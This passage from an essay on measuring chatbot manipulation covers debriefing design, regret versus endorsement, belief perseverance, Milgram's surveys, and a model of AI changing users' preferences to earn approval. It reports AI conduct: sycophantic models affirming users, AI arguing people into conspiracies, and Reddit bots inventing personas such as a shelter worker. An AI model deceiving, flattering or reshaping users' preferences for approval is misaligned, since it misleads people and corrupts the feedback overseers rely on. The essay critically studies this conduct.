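A study that used only messages containing the tactic would find 50 and 84 per cent in both cases and could not tell them apart. It would also need messages without the tactic, because people who merely dislike the conclusion accuse the honest chatbot more often too, while people who scrutinise messages better do not.

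Differences in percentage points become misleading near 0 or 100 per cent. If intense dislike pushed the second row up to 98 and 84 per cent, the gap would shrink to 14 points, as though dislike had made people worse at detecting the tactic. Psychologists avoid this with a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share who say yes when the tactic is present, *F* is the share who say yes when it is absent, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve (50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1). In the table, *d′* is 1 for people who agree, 1 for mere dislike and 2 for better detection. With 98 and 84 per cent, it is still about 1.

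The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues has a similar design, since it crossed agreement with whether the chatbot supplied facts. But supplying facts is not in itself manipulative, so a test of manipulation would need one chatbot that presents facts fairly and another that presents them selectively.

Coders have political opinions too, and a coder who dislikes the conclusion may find the tactic in both versions. Researchers can recruit coders from both sides, or write the two versions themselves so that they differ only in the passage with the tactic. They should also check whether participants noticed which side the chatbot was on. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants correctly said whether a chatbot had agreed with them, but they were less accurate when it disagreed, especially if it had presented itself as a member of their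 political group. The chatbot's respectful tone may have softened the disagreement.

### Adjusting the ratings

An evaluator who can't run the full crossed design can still keep agreement from distorting a comparison by comparing ratings separately for users who already agreed with the conclusion and users who did not. Suppose two chatbots use the same tactics, and each gets an average manipulation rating of 2.5 from users who already agreed and 4.0 from users who did not. If 80 per cent of the first chatbot's users agreed beforehand, its overall average is 2.8. If only 40 per cent of the second chatbot's users did, its overall average is 3.4, and it looks more manipulative although it behaved the same way.

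The simplest remedy is to have each chatbot argue for what half its users already believe and against what the other half believe. If the conversations have already taken place, the evaluator can instead compare ratings from users who agreed with the conclusion equally beforehand. In the example, weighting both groups equally gives each chatbot an average rating of 3.25.

Agreement has to be measured before the conversation. If a chatbot manipulates users who disagree with it into changing their minds, they may then rate it as leniently as its original supporters do. Sorting users by their opinion afterwards would count these converts as supporters and leave only those who resisted in the other group, so successful manipulation would look like ordinary agreement.

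Balancing also matters for chatbots that nobody has instructed to persuade. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model with its default behaviour was more likely to agree than disagree with users in all 30 tasks. Ratings collected from everyday use will therefore come mostly from people whose chatbot agreed with them.

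Some people would argue that the conclusion should count. They may accept frightening a smoker into quitting but not frightening her into buying a useless cure, even if the words are equally alarming. That is a defensible moral view, and several definitions of manipulation include harm, but it causes a problem when a single rating mixes the verdict on the aim with the verdict on the method. Researchers can ask about the two separately, or show people the same method serving opposite aims side by side, as Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest for debates about nudges. For example, a user who has just praised a chatbot's candour could read a transcript in which it used the same phrases to argue the opposite, and then rate both.

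Some conclusions can't be balanced against a respectable opposite. If a chatbot is trying to persuade people to hand over their savings, an evaluator will find few participants who already wanted to do so. She can still compare the chatbot with an honest adviser recommending an investment that people initially found as attractive as the chatbot's proposal.

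## Regret and endorsement after the tactics are revealed

Asking a persuadee whether she is happy with what happened combines two questions, even when she knows the chatbot's aim and tactics. She may endorse her new belief or decision but object to how the chatbot brought it about, or she may accept the method but regret the result.

Suppose the woman in the care home example moves her father into the home. A researcher then tells her that the chatbot had a hidden interest in the home and brought up the stairs to frighten her. She could react in four ways:

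| | Accepts the method | Objects to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the result | Her father likes the home, and she thinks it was fair to warn her about a fall. | Her father likes the home and she would choose it again, but she resents being frightened into it. |
| Regrets the result | Her father is miserable, but she thinks the warning was fair and that nobody could have known. | Her father is miserable, and she blames the chatbot for scaring her. |

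A person's view of the result of being persuaded depends partly on luck. Two women could have the same conversation about moving their fathers and feel differently about the move because one father made a friend in his first week. A person's view of the method used to persuade them is better evidence of manipulation, although a bad result may affect that view too.

Asking people only about regret can therefore give a badly wrong count of how many object to their treatment. Of 100 people, for example, 45 might endorse the result and accept the method, 30 might endorse the result but object to the method, 10 might regret only the result, and 15 might regret the result and object to the method. A survey about regret would count 25 people, missing 30 of the 45 who object to the method and including 10 who don't.

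### Christman's test of an attitude's history

The philosopher John Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005) that people are autonomous when they can make competent decisions and the values behind those decisions are their own. On his account, an attitude is not a person's own if she would disavow it on learning how she acquired it. Christman imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If this discovery would make her reject her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt.

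Christman calls this reaction alienation. An alienated person feels bad about the attitude, experiences it as an outside constraint and wants to be rid of it. The test is easier to pass than one that requires wholehearted approval, because people can have mixed feelings about an attitude without wanting to reject it.

A person can pass the test while objecting to how they came to hold an attitude, as long as they accept the attitude in light of that history. Christman gives the example of someone who thinks his upbringing was too strict but accepts the way he turned out. The woman who resents the chatbot's scare tactics but would choose the home again also passes.

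An earlier version of the theory would have treated her differently. Alfred Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes Christman's original condition, that a person did not resist the development of a desire and would not have resisted had she attended to it. The woman fails this condition if she would have ended the conversation on realising that the chatbot was trying to scare her. Evaluators measuring manipulation should probably ask the older question, "Would you have let this continue if you had known?", as well as "Do you still hold this view now that you know?"

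Both versions face the objection that manipulation can also affect how a person reflects. A man who learns that a sect deprived him of sleep to convert him might say he is grateful, because otherwise he would never have seen the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes how this could lead to an infinite regress. If his first judgment needs the approval of a second, which may be just as tainted, he seems to need a third to check the second, and so on.

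Christman replies that the reflection must itself be free of factors that fix its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that left little chance to ask questions. This stops the regress because it requires facts about the man's circumstances, not another of his judgments. But someone else then has to decide which circumstances distort reflection, so the persuadee's own judgment can't be the whole test. A ten-minute chat about pension funds is unlikely to damage anyone's ability to reflect on it afterwards, but months of daily conversation with a companion chatbot might.

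Reflection can also unsettle sound attitudes. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake them both. Similarly, a debriefing that invites people to reconsider an opinion could weaken it even when they had good reasons for holding it.

### Sunstein's standard and the preferences an influence creates

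In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is about outcomes. It works best when people already had a clear goal, for example, when a smoker who has long wanted to quit is glad that a reminder helped her do it.

Sunstein acknowledged in a 2018 article that the standard may be inconclusive when a nudge creates the preference by which people later judge it. Suppose a company enrols its staff in a green electricity tariff unless they opt out, and a year later most say they are glad. If they would have been equally glad to be enrolled in a cheaper, dirtier tariff, both tariffs meet the standard, and the company can't use it to choose between them.

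One reply is to rely on what people wanted before the nudge, if they had a view, and otherwise on what well-informed people choose when they aren't nudged. Researchers can also test for the problem by randomly steering half the participants towards each option, revealing what they did, and asking participants whether they endorse the option they got. If 80 per cent of each group do, their endorsement is weak evidence of which option is better. Both options may be good, so this result wouldn't show that anyone was harmed.

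A more basic limitation is that someone can be better off and still have a complaint. If a friend lies to get a woman to a doctor, the lie may save her life, and she may be thankful for the result but still object to the lie. Sunstein's standard helps with the rows of the table above, but an evaluator of manipulation also needs a standard for the columns.

### Measuring informed judgments

The easiest measure is to have people rate the original claim again after the reveal. If the woman's support for the care home was 30 before the conversation, 60 after it and 35 after the reveal, her support has lost 25 of the 30 points it gained. This measures whether she keeps her new belief after the reveal, but not whether she objects to the chatbot's methods.

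People who drop a belief after the tactics are revealed may do so because they have learned that it was false, since debriefings often correct false claims too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), every participant whom an AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory completed a structured corrective debriefing before leaving. Researchers could separate the effect of revealing the tactics from that of the corrections by giving everyone the corrections but describing the tactics to only a random half.

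Offering people the choice again gives their verdict a real consequence. Salvi and colleagues did this by giving readers a second chance to swap their book for a dollar. This measures whether people still want what they chose, but not whether they resent the sales pitch.

Researchers who have deceived participants can also ask them for permission to use their data. A refusal is closer to a complaint about treatment, since a person can keep her new opinion and still want to withdraw from the study. But people also refuse because they value their privacy, and agree because they want to help science. They may also object to the experimenter's deception but not to what the chatbot did. Asking the same question of people who talked to a neutral chatbot would show how many refuse for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

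Following up some weeks later lets researchers record second thoughts after any initial anger or embarrassment has faded, and regret that arises only when the consequences become clear. By then, however, some participants will have forgotten what the researchers told them, others won't reply, and luck will have had more time to affect how participants feel about the result.

None of these measures replaces asking the persuadee directly about the method, such as whether it was acceptable for the chatbot to persuade her in that way. Researchers should ask this before any question about how things turned out.

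### Objecting to the distortion and choosing the text

People can object to something an AI system does and still choose its product. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. For each proposal, an AI model wrote another paragraph based on the writer's rating, notes or full text. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion and then chose which of the two paragraphs they preferred for explaining their view.

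Participants preferred the AI version in 63.0 per cent of cases and their own in 15.7 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. They had edited the AI version in only 23 per cent of cases. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own words had.

Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, but also 4.5 points more extreme. In principle, writers were more tolerant of AI making their writing clearer (80.8 out of 100 on average) than of AI making their political views seem more extreme (35.0).

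Röttger and colleagues ran a second study, with 669 new writers, to test whether writers simply didn't know about the distortions. They warned some of the writers before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose a version. The warning said, for example, that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw no warning preferred the AI version in 57.8 per cent of cases, and the groups that saw warnings did not differ significantly from them.

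This falls short of an informed judgment. The warnings described what AI tends to do, and a writer could accept that and still assume her own paragraph was fine. In a real reveal, she would see how readers had rated both of her paragraphs and then choose again. The study also split 669 writers among four groups, so it could have missed a modest effect.

It is also consistent to dislike one feature of a text and prefer the text as a whole, just as a patient may dislike a drug's side effects and still take it. A third study suggests that the writers faced a trade-off of this kind. Röttger and colleagues generated several AI paragraphs for each writer and selected the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also made writers seem less confident and less clear than the usual AI versions did. Writers preferred the AI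 text in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent.

The AI changed how the writers came across, not what they believed, so these studies don't measure regret about persuasion. But they suggest that a persuadee could sincerely say both that she minds a tactic and that she would use the chatbot again.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Regret also appears in everyday use, where no researcher reveals the tactics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions out of line with their own values. This is broader than manipulation. Users often asked for the influence, for instance by having Claude decide whether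 a partner was "toxic" or write their messages to an ex.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the harm had actually occurred in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs (roughly 720) and 0.018 per cent for actions (roughly 270).

To see whether users approved, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated interactions.

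| Type of distortion | Example | Approval when there was a risk | Approval once harm had apparently occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that a user is under surveillance | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Claude declares who is in the wrong in a relationship | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Claude scripts a message that the user sends | Above average | Well below average |

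People seem to recognise harm to their values and actions but not to their beliefs, at least partly because of how the researchers identified harm. Evidence that Claude had distorted a user's actions or value judgments often included an expression of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. A user who sent a message that didn't reflect her values and was pleased with it would probably not have been counted as harmed.

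For beliefs, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Most of these users went on believing what Claude had confirmed. The count would not include anyone who realised their mistake elsewhere and never came back to say so.

Users who had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached said things like "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". Some of their complaints were about the method as well as the result, since they felt that the words were not their own. But nobody had explained any tactics to them. They had often learned that something was wrong when the other person blocked them, rejected them or started a fight.

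A user who wrongly believes that her colleagues are spying on her may never get a clear sign of her mistake. She could lose friends over the belief and take their anger as further proof. Whether people come to regret an influence therefore depends partly on whether events expose the mistake. A low rate of regret is weakest as evidence when the false belief leads people to explain away the events that might have exposed it.

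### What Reddit users credited before the reveal

In one case, a large group of people later learned that AI had been arguing with them. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even in part, they can award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there.

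Some of the replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from earlier posts. According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), these replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, and replies without personal details 17 per cent. Replies from a model trained on comments that had won deltas earned one 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people's replies. The figures cover 478 of the original 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded the rest after they had been deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent.

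A delta credits a reply with changing someone's view, but it is an uninformed endorsement because the person awarding it doesn't know who or what wrote the reply. The researchers reported that no user ever raised the concern that AI had written their comments. However, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit had hidden 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts from other users within two weeks.

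### What people said afterwards

The forum's moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. They asked the university to prevent publication and called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) describes members as outraged that they had unknowingly been research subjects and that the AI had posed as people such as a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers at first defended the secrecy as necessary, then apologised and decided not to publish.

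Some people condemned the method but not its purpose. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated but thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), another moderator said that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, but that these researchers had been "actively manipulating members".

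The reports by NPR, Ho and Retraction Watch quote no one who had given a delta to one of the AI accounts, so the outrage doesn't show that persuaded people withdrew their approval once they knew the truth. The forum has millions of members, and most of those who were angry had probably never talked with the AI. The moderators' request to block publication resembles a refusal to let researchers use the data, but it came from representatives of the community, not from the people whose views had changed.

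The complaints also mix several grievances. A member might object to being experimented on without consent, AI comments in a forum that banned them, the profiling, or the false identities. Only some of these concern how the AI persuaded people. If a company had used the same tactics to sell something, every complaint except the one about unethical research would still apply.

The false identities matter most for whether users would stand by their deltas after the reveal. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 42.9 per cent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a race or a history of trauma. In one comment quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen first-hand how talk of "men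 vs women" hurts vulnerable people.

Someone persuaded by that comment would have good reason to change her mind back, because the shelter worker did not exist and nobody had seen what the comment described. Learning that AI wrote an argument about teachers' pay would not take away any evidence from a reader who could check the argument herself. The researchers or moderators could have shown each person who gave a delta the reply that earned it and explained who wrote it and which claims were invented. They could then have asked separately whether she still held her new view and whether she wanted to take the delta back, since she could reasonably keep the view and withdraw the delta.

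## Effects and approval that outlast the debriefing

A Reddit user who learns that the shelter worker never existed may still believe part of what the comment told her. She may also decide that she doesn't mind, because it is unpleasant to think that a stranger's invention changed her views. By the time she learns the facts, the comment may have changed both her beliefs and how she judges its influence, so knowing the facts may not free her judgment from that influence, although it is supposed to.

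### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. They then told each participant, at random, that she had succeeded or failed. Later they admitted that the feedback was random, and the participants accepted that it was meaningless. Even so, those told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had failed.

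Ross and colleagues ran two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. In the second, observers who watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the participant's ability. Vanity and hurt feelings can't explain this, because the observers had no stake in the score.

The proposed explanation is that people start explaining the feedback to themselves as soon as they get it. A student who hears that she did well may remember how quickly she notices when a friend is upset, while one who hears that she did badly may remember a friend whose unhappiness she missed. After the researchers withdraw the score, the student still has the memory, which may be accurate and looks like independent evidence of her ability. She doesn't notice that a different score would have brought a different memory to mind.

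A 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper and others supports this account. Participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. The researchers then said they did not know what had happened to the patient, but participants still thought the event they had explained was more likely than other people did.

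In their standard "outcome" debriefing, Ross and colleagues told participants only that the feedback was false and random. In a "process" debriefing, they also discussed how impressions can outlast the evidence for them. The process debriefing generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

A researcher who tells the woman in the care home example only that the chatbot had a hidden interest is giving her an outcome debriefing. While the chatbot was frightening her, she may have thought of her own reasons for the move, such as a neighbour who broke a hip. In a process debriefing, the researcher would point out that she thought of those reasons while she was frightened, and that they will still seem convincing.

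The reasons that remain could also be good ones. The students' scores were random, but a chatbot's arguments can lead someone to a true belief, so a belief that survives the reveal isn't necessarily a mistake. Without an honest chatbot for comparison, Smith and colleagues can't tell whether participants' remaining intention to follow the advice was left over from the manipulation or reflected a sensible opinion of the advice. To separate the two, a study could steer random halves of the participants towards opposite conclusions, as with the nudges, and then give everyone the same full account of both chatbots' arguments. Any remaining disagreement between the halves would come from which chatbot they had talked to.

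### Corrections that people remember but don't use

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) found a similar problem with corrections to a news story. Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, one of which said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message said that the closet had been empty. When asked why the fire had been so intense, many participants still blamed the paint and gas, though they could recall the correction. Johnson and Seifert called this the *continued influence effect*. It was weaker when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson, to replace the one it ruled out.

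Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that misinformation still had a small average effect after it was corrected, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = .045). Corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly, or when the correction came late. All three conditions could apply to someone who has consulted the same chatbot for months, but the last two apply much less to a participant debriefed ten minutes after a single chat.

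Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, tested how detailed a debriefing needs to be. In their second study, 439 students watched a video of a theft. Half of them then answered questions that contained two false details, a red jacket (it was grey) and a stolen camera (it was a wallet). Some students got no debriefing, and some got a typical one, which told them that there had been misinformation and why. Others got an enhanced version that also explained how memory errors arise and identified the camera as false, but did not mention the jacket. The table shows what share of the students who at first accepted the false detail repeated it about a week later.

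| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera | 76% | 65% | 18% |

The typical debriefing made little difference. The enhanced one nearly removed the error about the camera. Even among students who had not accepted that detail at first, 10 per cent gave it a week later. But the same students still reported the red jacket, a false detail that nobody had pointed out to them. The general explanation of misinformation and memory errors did not help them find it. A debriefing that lists a chatbot's tactics may fail in the same way unless it also identifies the specific false claims.

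People can also lose a belief but keep traces of the experience. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which researchers led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, 38 per cent of those who had formed the false memory no longer believed in the ride but still had remnants of the memory. One accepted that it never happened but said, "I really still have images of the balloon." Researchers who asked only about belief would count this person as fully recovered. The woman in the care home example might likewise stop believing that her father is about to fall but still picture him at the bottom of the stairs whenever she thinks about the move.

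Detailed corrections appear to work well against AI persuasion, at least for a while. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had an AI model argue for a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. After each false claim was rebutted in a second conversation, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level.

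Comparison with another group in the study suggests that this reversal was incomplete. Participants whose AI had argued against the theory from the beginning ended 12.1 points below their starting belief. Belief fell about 6 points less among those who first heard the case for the theory and then the correction. The gap may be a remnant of the first conversation, or the correction may have been less thorough than a full conversation against the theory. In the second study, the two groups ended 12.9 and 3.2 points below their starting belief, respectively. Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the correction, when participants also knew what the researchers thought the right answer was.

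A debriefing that names false claims helps less when the persuader misled people with true ones. In the third study, the model had instructions to use only accurate arguments, and about 6 per cent of its claims for the conspiracy theories were clearly false, yet belief still rose by 4.6 points. After such a conversation there are few false claims to correct, so the debriefing would have to supply the context that the model left out.

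Waiting some months before asking persuadees for their judgment doesn't solve the problem, because most persuasion wears off even without a debriefing. In the first two studies of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on attitudes was 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation and 1.9 points when researchers contacted participants again months later. A researcher who finds almost no effect half a year after a debriefing can't credit the debriefing without a comparison group that didn't get one. Greenspan and Loftus had such a group, and told its members the truth at the end of the second session.

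### Approval as self-justification

Even someone who has dropped every false belief may approve of how they were influenced for a bad reason. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and they try to reconcile them. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as sensible may be uncomfortable admitting that she let a chatbot frighten her into a decision about her father. She can't undo the decision, but she can ease the discomfort by concluding that the chatbot did her a favour.

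Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) studied a version of this called *effort justification*, in which people value something more because they went through a lot to get it. They recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex. To join, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, others read much milder words, and the rest faced no test. All of them then listened to what they believed was a discussion by their new group, but was actually a recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, made as dull as possible. The women who took the embarrassing test rated the discussion and its members more highly than the others did.

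In 1966, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson repeated the experiment with electric shocks. Stronger shocks made people like the group more only if they had taken the shocks in order to join it. This fits self-justification better than the idea that anything seems pleasant after an ordeal. Both experiments show that an unpleasant method can raise people's opinion of the result. But people rated the group, not the initiation, so the experiments leave open whether they also came to approve of the method.

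Choosing something can have a similar effect without any suffering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. Dissonance seems to contribute, but the change also partly reflects people learning what they like, and it is most common when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Readers choosing among thousands of unfamiliar books fit that description. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some readers who kept a sponsored book after the debriefing may have liked it better because they had picked it. People can also talk themselves into an opinion by defending it, as seems to have happened to the Swedish students who argued for survey answers they had never given.

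Self-justification can also work against the persuader. Someone who has lost money on a foolish purchase can protect her opinion of herself by saying that the salesman tricked her, even if he was honest. So dissonance may make persuadees judge the persuader too leniently when they are committed to the result and too harshly when they want to disown it.

### Milgram's glad participants

The best-known approval ratings from deceived people come from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies in the early 1960s. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* recounts that Milgram told volunteers they were helping with research on punishment and memory, and had them give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the learner was acting, but two thirds of the volunteers continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

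Milgram later sent participants a report on the research and asked how they felt about having taken part. He reported that 43.5 per cent were very glad and 40.2 per cent were glad. A textbook published by Macmillan gives the rounded total, 84 per cent. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* gives the separate figures as 43 and 40 per cent, and adds that 1.3 per cent were sorry or very sorry. Most of the rest were neither glad nor sorry.

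Milgram used the survey to answer the psychologist Diana Baumrind, who had argued in 1964 that it was wrong to put participants through stress, humiliation and loss of dignity. A course reader from the online education company Alison adds that she objected to how detached he sounded when he described their turmoil. But participants' being glad they took part doesn't answer her complaint, which was about the method. A report quoted in The Dish's *A Slightly Less Horrible Humanity* says that 64 per cent of respondents were not bothered at all once the experiment was over. If the other 36 per cent were bothered at least a little, and 84 per cent were glad, then at least 20 per cent (84 + 36 − 100) were both.

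For *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), the writer and psychologist Gina Perry searched Milgram's archive and interviewed former participants. She found that most participants left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake, although according to Discover, Milgram told people the truth as soon as the experiment ended. She also found that many had to wait months for the written report, so some may have filled in the questionnaire just after discovering that they had not hurt anyone, which would make most people glad. Some of the participants she met were still troubled by the experience decades later.

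In *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015), Alex Haslam, Stephen Reicher and colleagues examined comments from Milgram's participants in Box 44 of the archive. They argue that participants were happy because Milgram had convinced them that they were contributing to a worthy scientific cause. The researchers think the main ethical problem was less the stress participants felt than the beliefs Milgram promoted to relieve it, which also justified harming other people. On this reading, participants' approval was sincere, but their reason for approving came from Milgram, who had deceived them.

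Other evidence makes it less certain that people held this reason at the time. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed interviews recorded straight after the experiment. The British Psychological Society contrasts these with the survey, which participants completed long after the debriefing and which may contain justifications they had constructed since. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher (2018) acknowledge that relatively few people in the interviews cited a commitment to science, and that participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, but they don't think this contradicts their account. The interviews were also about why people gave shocks, which needn't be why they were glad afterwards.

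Participants may simply have thought the study was valuable, as many psychologists still do. If their approval was self-justification, people who had given every shock should have been more approving than those who refused to go on, because they had the most to justify. Discover reports little difference between the two groups. That counts somewhat against self-justification, though those who refused had usually given many shocks first, and had their own reason to look back with satisfaction.

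Greenspan and Loftus offer more direct evidence that an explanation can raise approval. On a five-point scale, students rated their experience of the study at 3.7 with no debriefing, 4.0 with the typical one and 4.2 with the enhanced one. Their ratings differed most on how much they felt they had learned. Nobody had suffered, so there was little to justify, and students who got a fuller explanation may well have learned more.

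A participant who hears that her data will help protect others from manipulation may say she is glad she took part. Helping others is a good reason to approve of the experiment but not of the chatbot, and a careless evaluator could count her answer as endorsement of the chatbot's influence. Researchers can avoid this confusion by first revealing the chatbot's tactics, then asking participants whether it treated them acceptably, and only then explaining the study's purpose.

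### Scoring an outcome by changed preferences

Training an AI system to earn people's approval afterwards gives it an incentive to change what they approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. In the usual model, an AI system learns to maximise a score based on what happens. The paper adds that the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state" (her current preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change.

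Let *R*<sub>before</sub>(*x*) be the score a woman would give option *x* under her initial preferences, and *R*<sub>after *x*</sub>(*x*) the score she gives it under the preferences she has once the system has carried it out. A system that maximises the first score has to find something she already wants. In the second score, *x* affects both the option she rates and the preferences she rates it with, so an option can score well either by suiting her preferences or by changing them in its favour.

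In an invented example, an assistant can arrange for a woman to hike with her friends on Saturday, which leaves her preferences as they are, or it can talk her into spending Saturdays on an online game, which changes them.

| Option | Score with initial preferences | Score with changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 1 |
| Arrange the hike | 6 | 3 |
| Persuade her to play the game | 2 | 9 |

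The hike wins by 6 to 2 if we use her initial preferences. If we score each option by the preferences she would have afterwards, the game wins by 9 to 6, because the hike leaves her preferences unchanged and so still scores 6. If an evaluator asked her afterwards, she would truthfully say that she was happier with the game. Sunstein faced the same difficulty in judging nudges by preferences the nudges had created.

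Adding up both columns doesn't help, because a strong enough new preference can outweigh the old one. The game gets 11 and the hike 9. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that the system's action must rate at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The hike passes (6 is more than 4, and 3 is more than 1), but the game fails because her initial self would rather the assistant did nothing.

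Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He scores each exposure to conspiracy content at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If his final preferences count, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone, even when the system acts only once. If he scores each exposure as it happens, the first gets −100 and each later one +100, so the total becomes positive at the third exposure. Under the strict rule, the system can only leave him alone.

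The initial self isn't always the right judge. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, scoring by those preferences means keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. The Saturday example would also look different if the woman usually drank alone, and the assistant could either order her wine or talk her into joining a running club. The scores could be the same, with the club in place of the game, and the strict rule would then forbid the assistant to help her change, because the scores don't distinguish a good influence from a bad one.

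Another option is to score the system by the preferences the person would have had without it, which a control group can estimate on average. Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't reward the system for helping people improve more than they would have on their own. They compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. They also liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to scoring by final preferences, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

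A debriefing adds a third set of preferences, those the woman has once she knows what the assistant did. Her informed judgment would favour the hike if the debriefing fully restored her initial preferences, but she may still endorse the game if part of the change persists. Let *r* be the share of the change that remains. Her score for the hike is then 6 − 3*r* and her score for the game is 2 + 7*r*. The game scores higher whenever *r* is more than 0.4, so the debriefing would have to undo at least 60 per cent of the change before she stopped preferring the game. Self-justification would raise that figure, because it adds to the score of whatever she has been doing on Saturdays.

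Kanwal and Tran propose to constrain how preferences change instead of choosing one set of preferences to satisfy. They want people's values to develop in ways that are "reflectively endorsed", coherent, grounded in good evidence and protected from manipulation. A system could not meet the last three conditions by persuading people to approve of it.

They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, so a person can judge a want against a deeper value. The woman may want to play the game every Saturday and still, on reflection, object to wanting it because she cares about being a good friend. Her objection would be evidence against the influence even though her final satisfaction was 9. But a companion chatbot that talked to her for a year could change what she thinks friendship requires, and she would then approve of her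 new wants because they fit her changed values. Asking her whether she endorses the change might also influence her answer, since Kanwal and Tran note that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

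## Fraud victims who do not say they were defrauded

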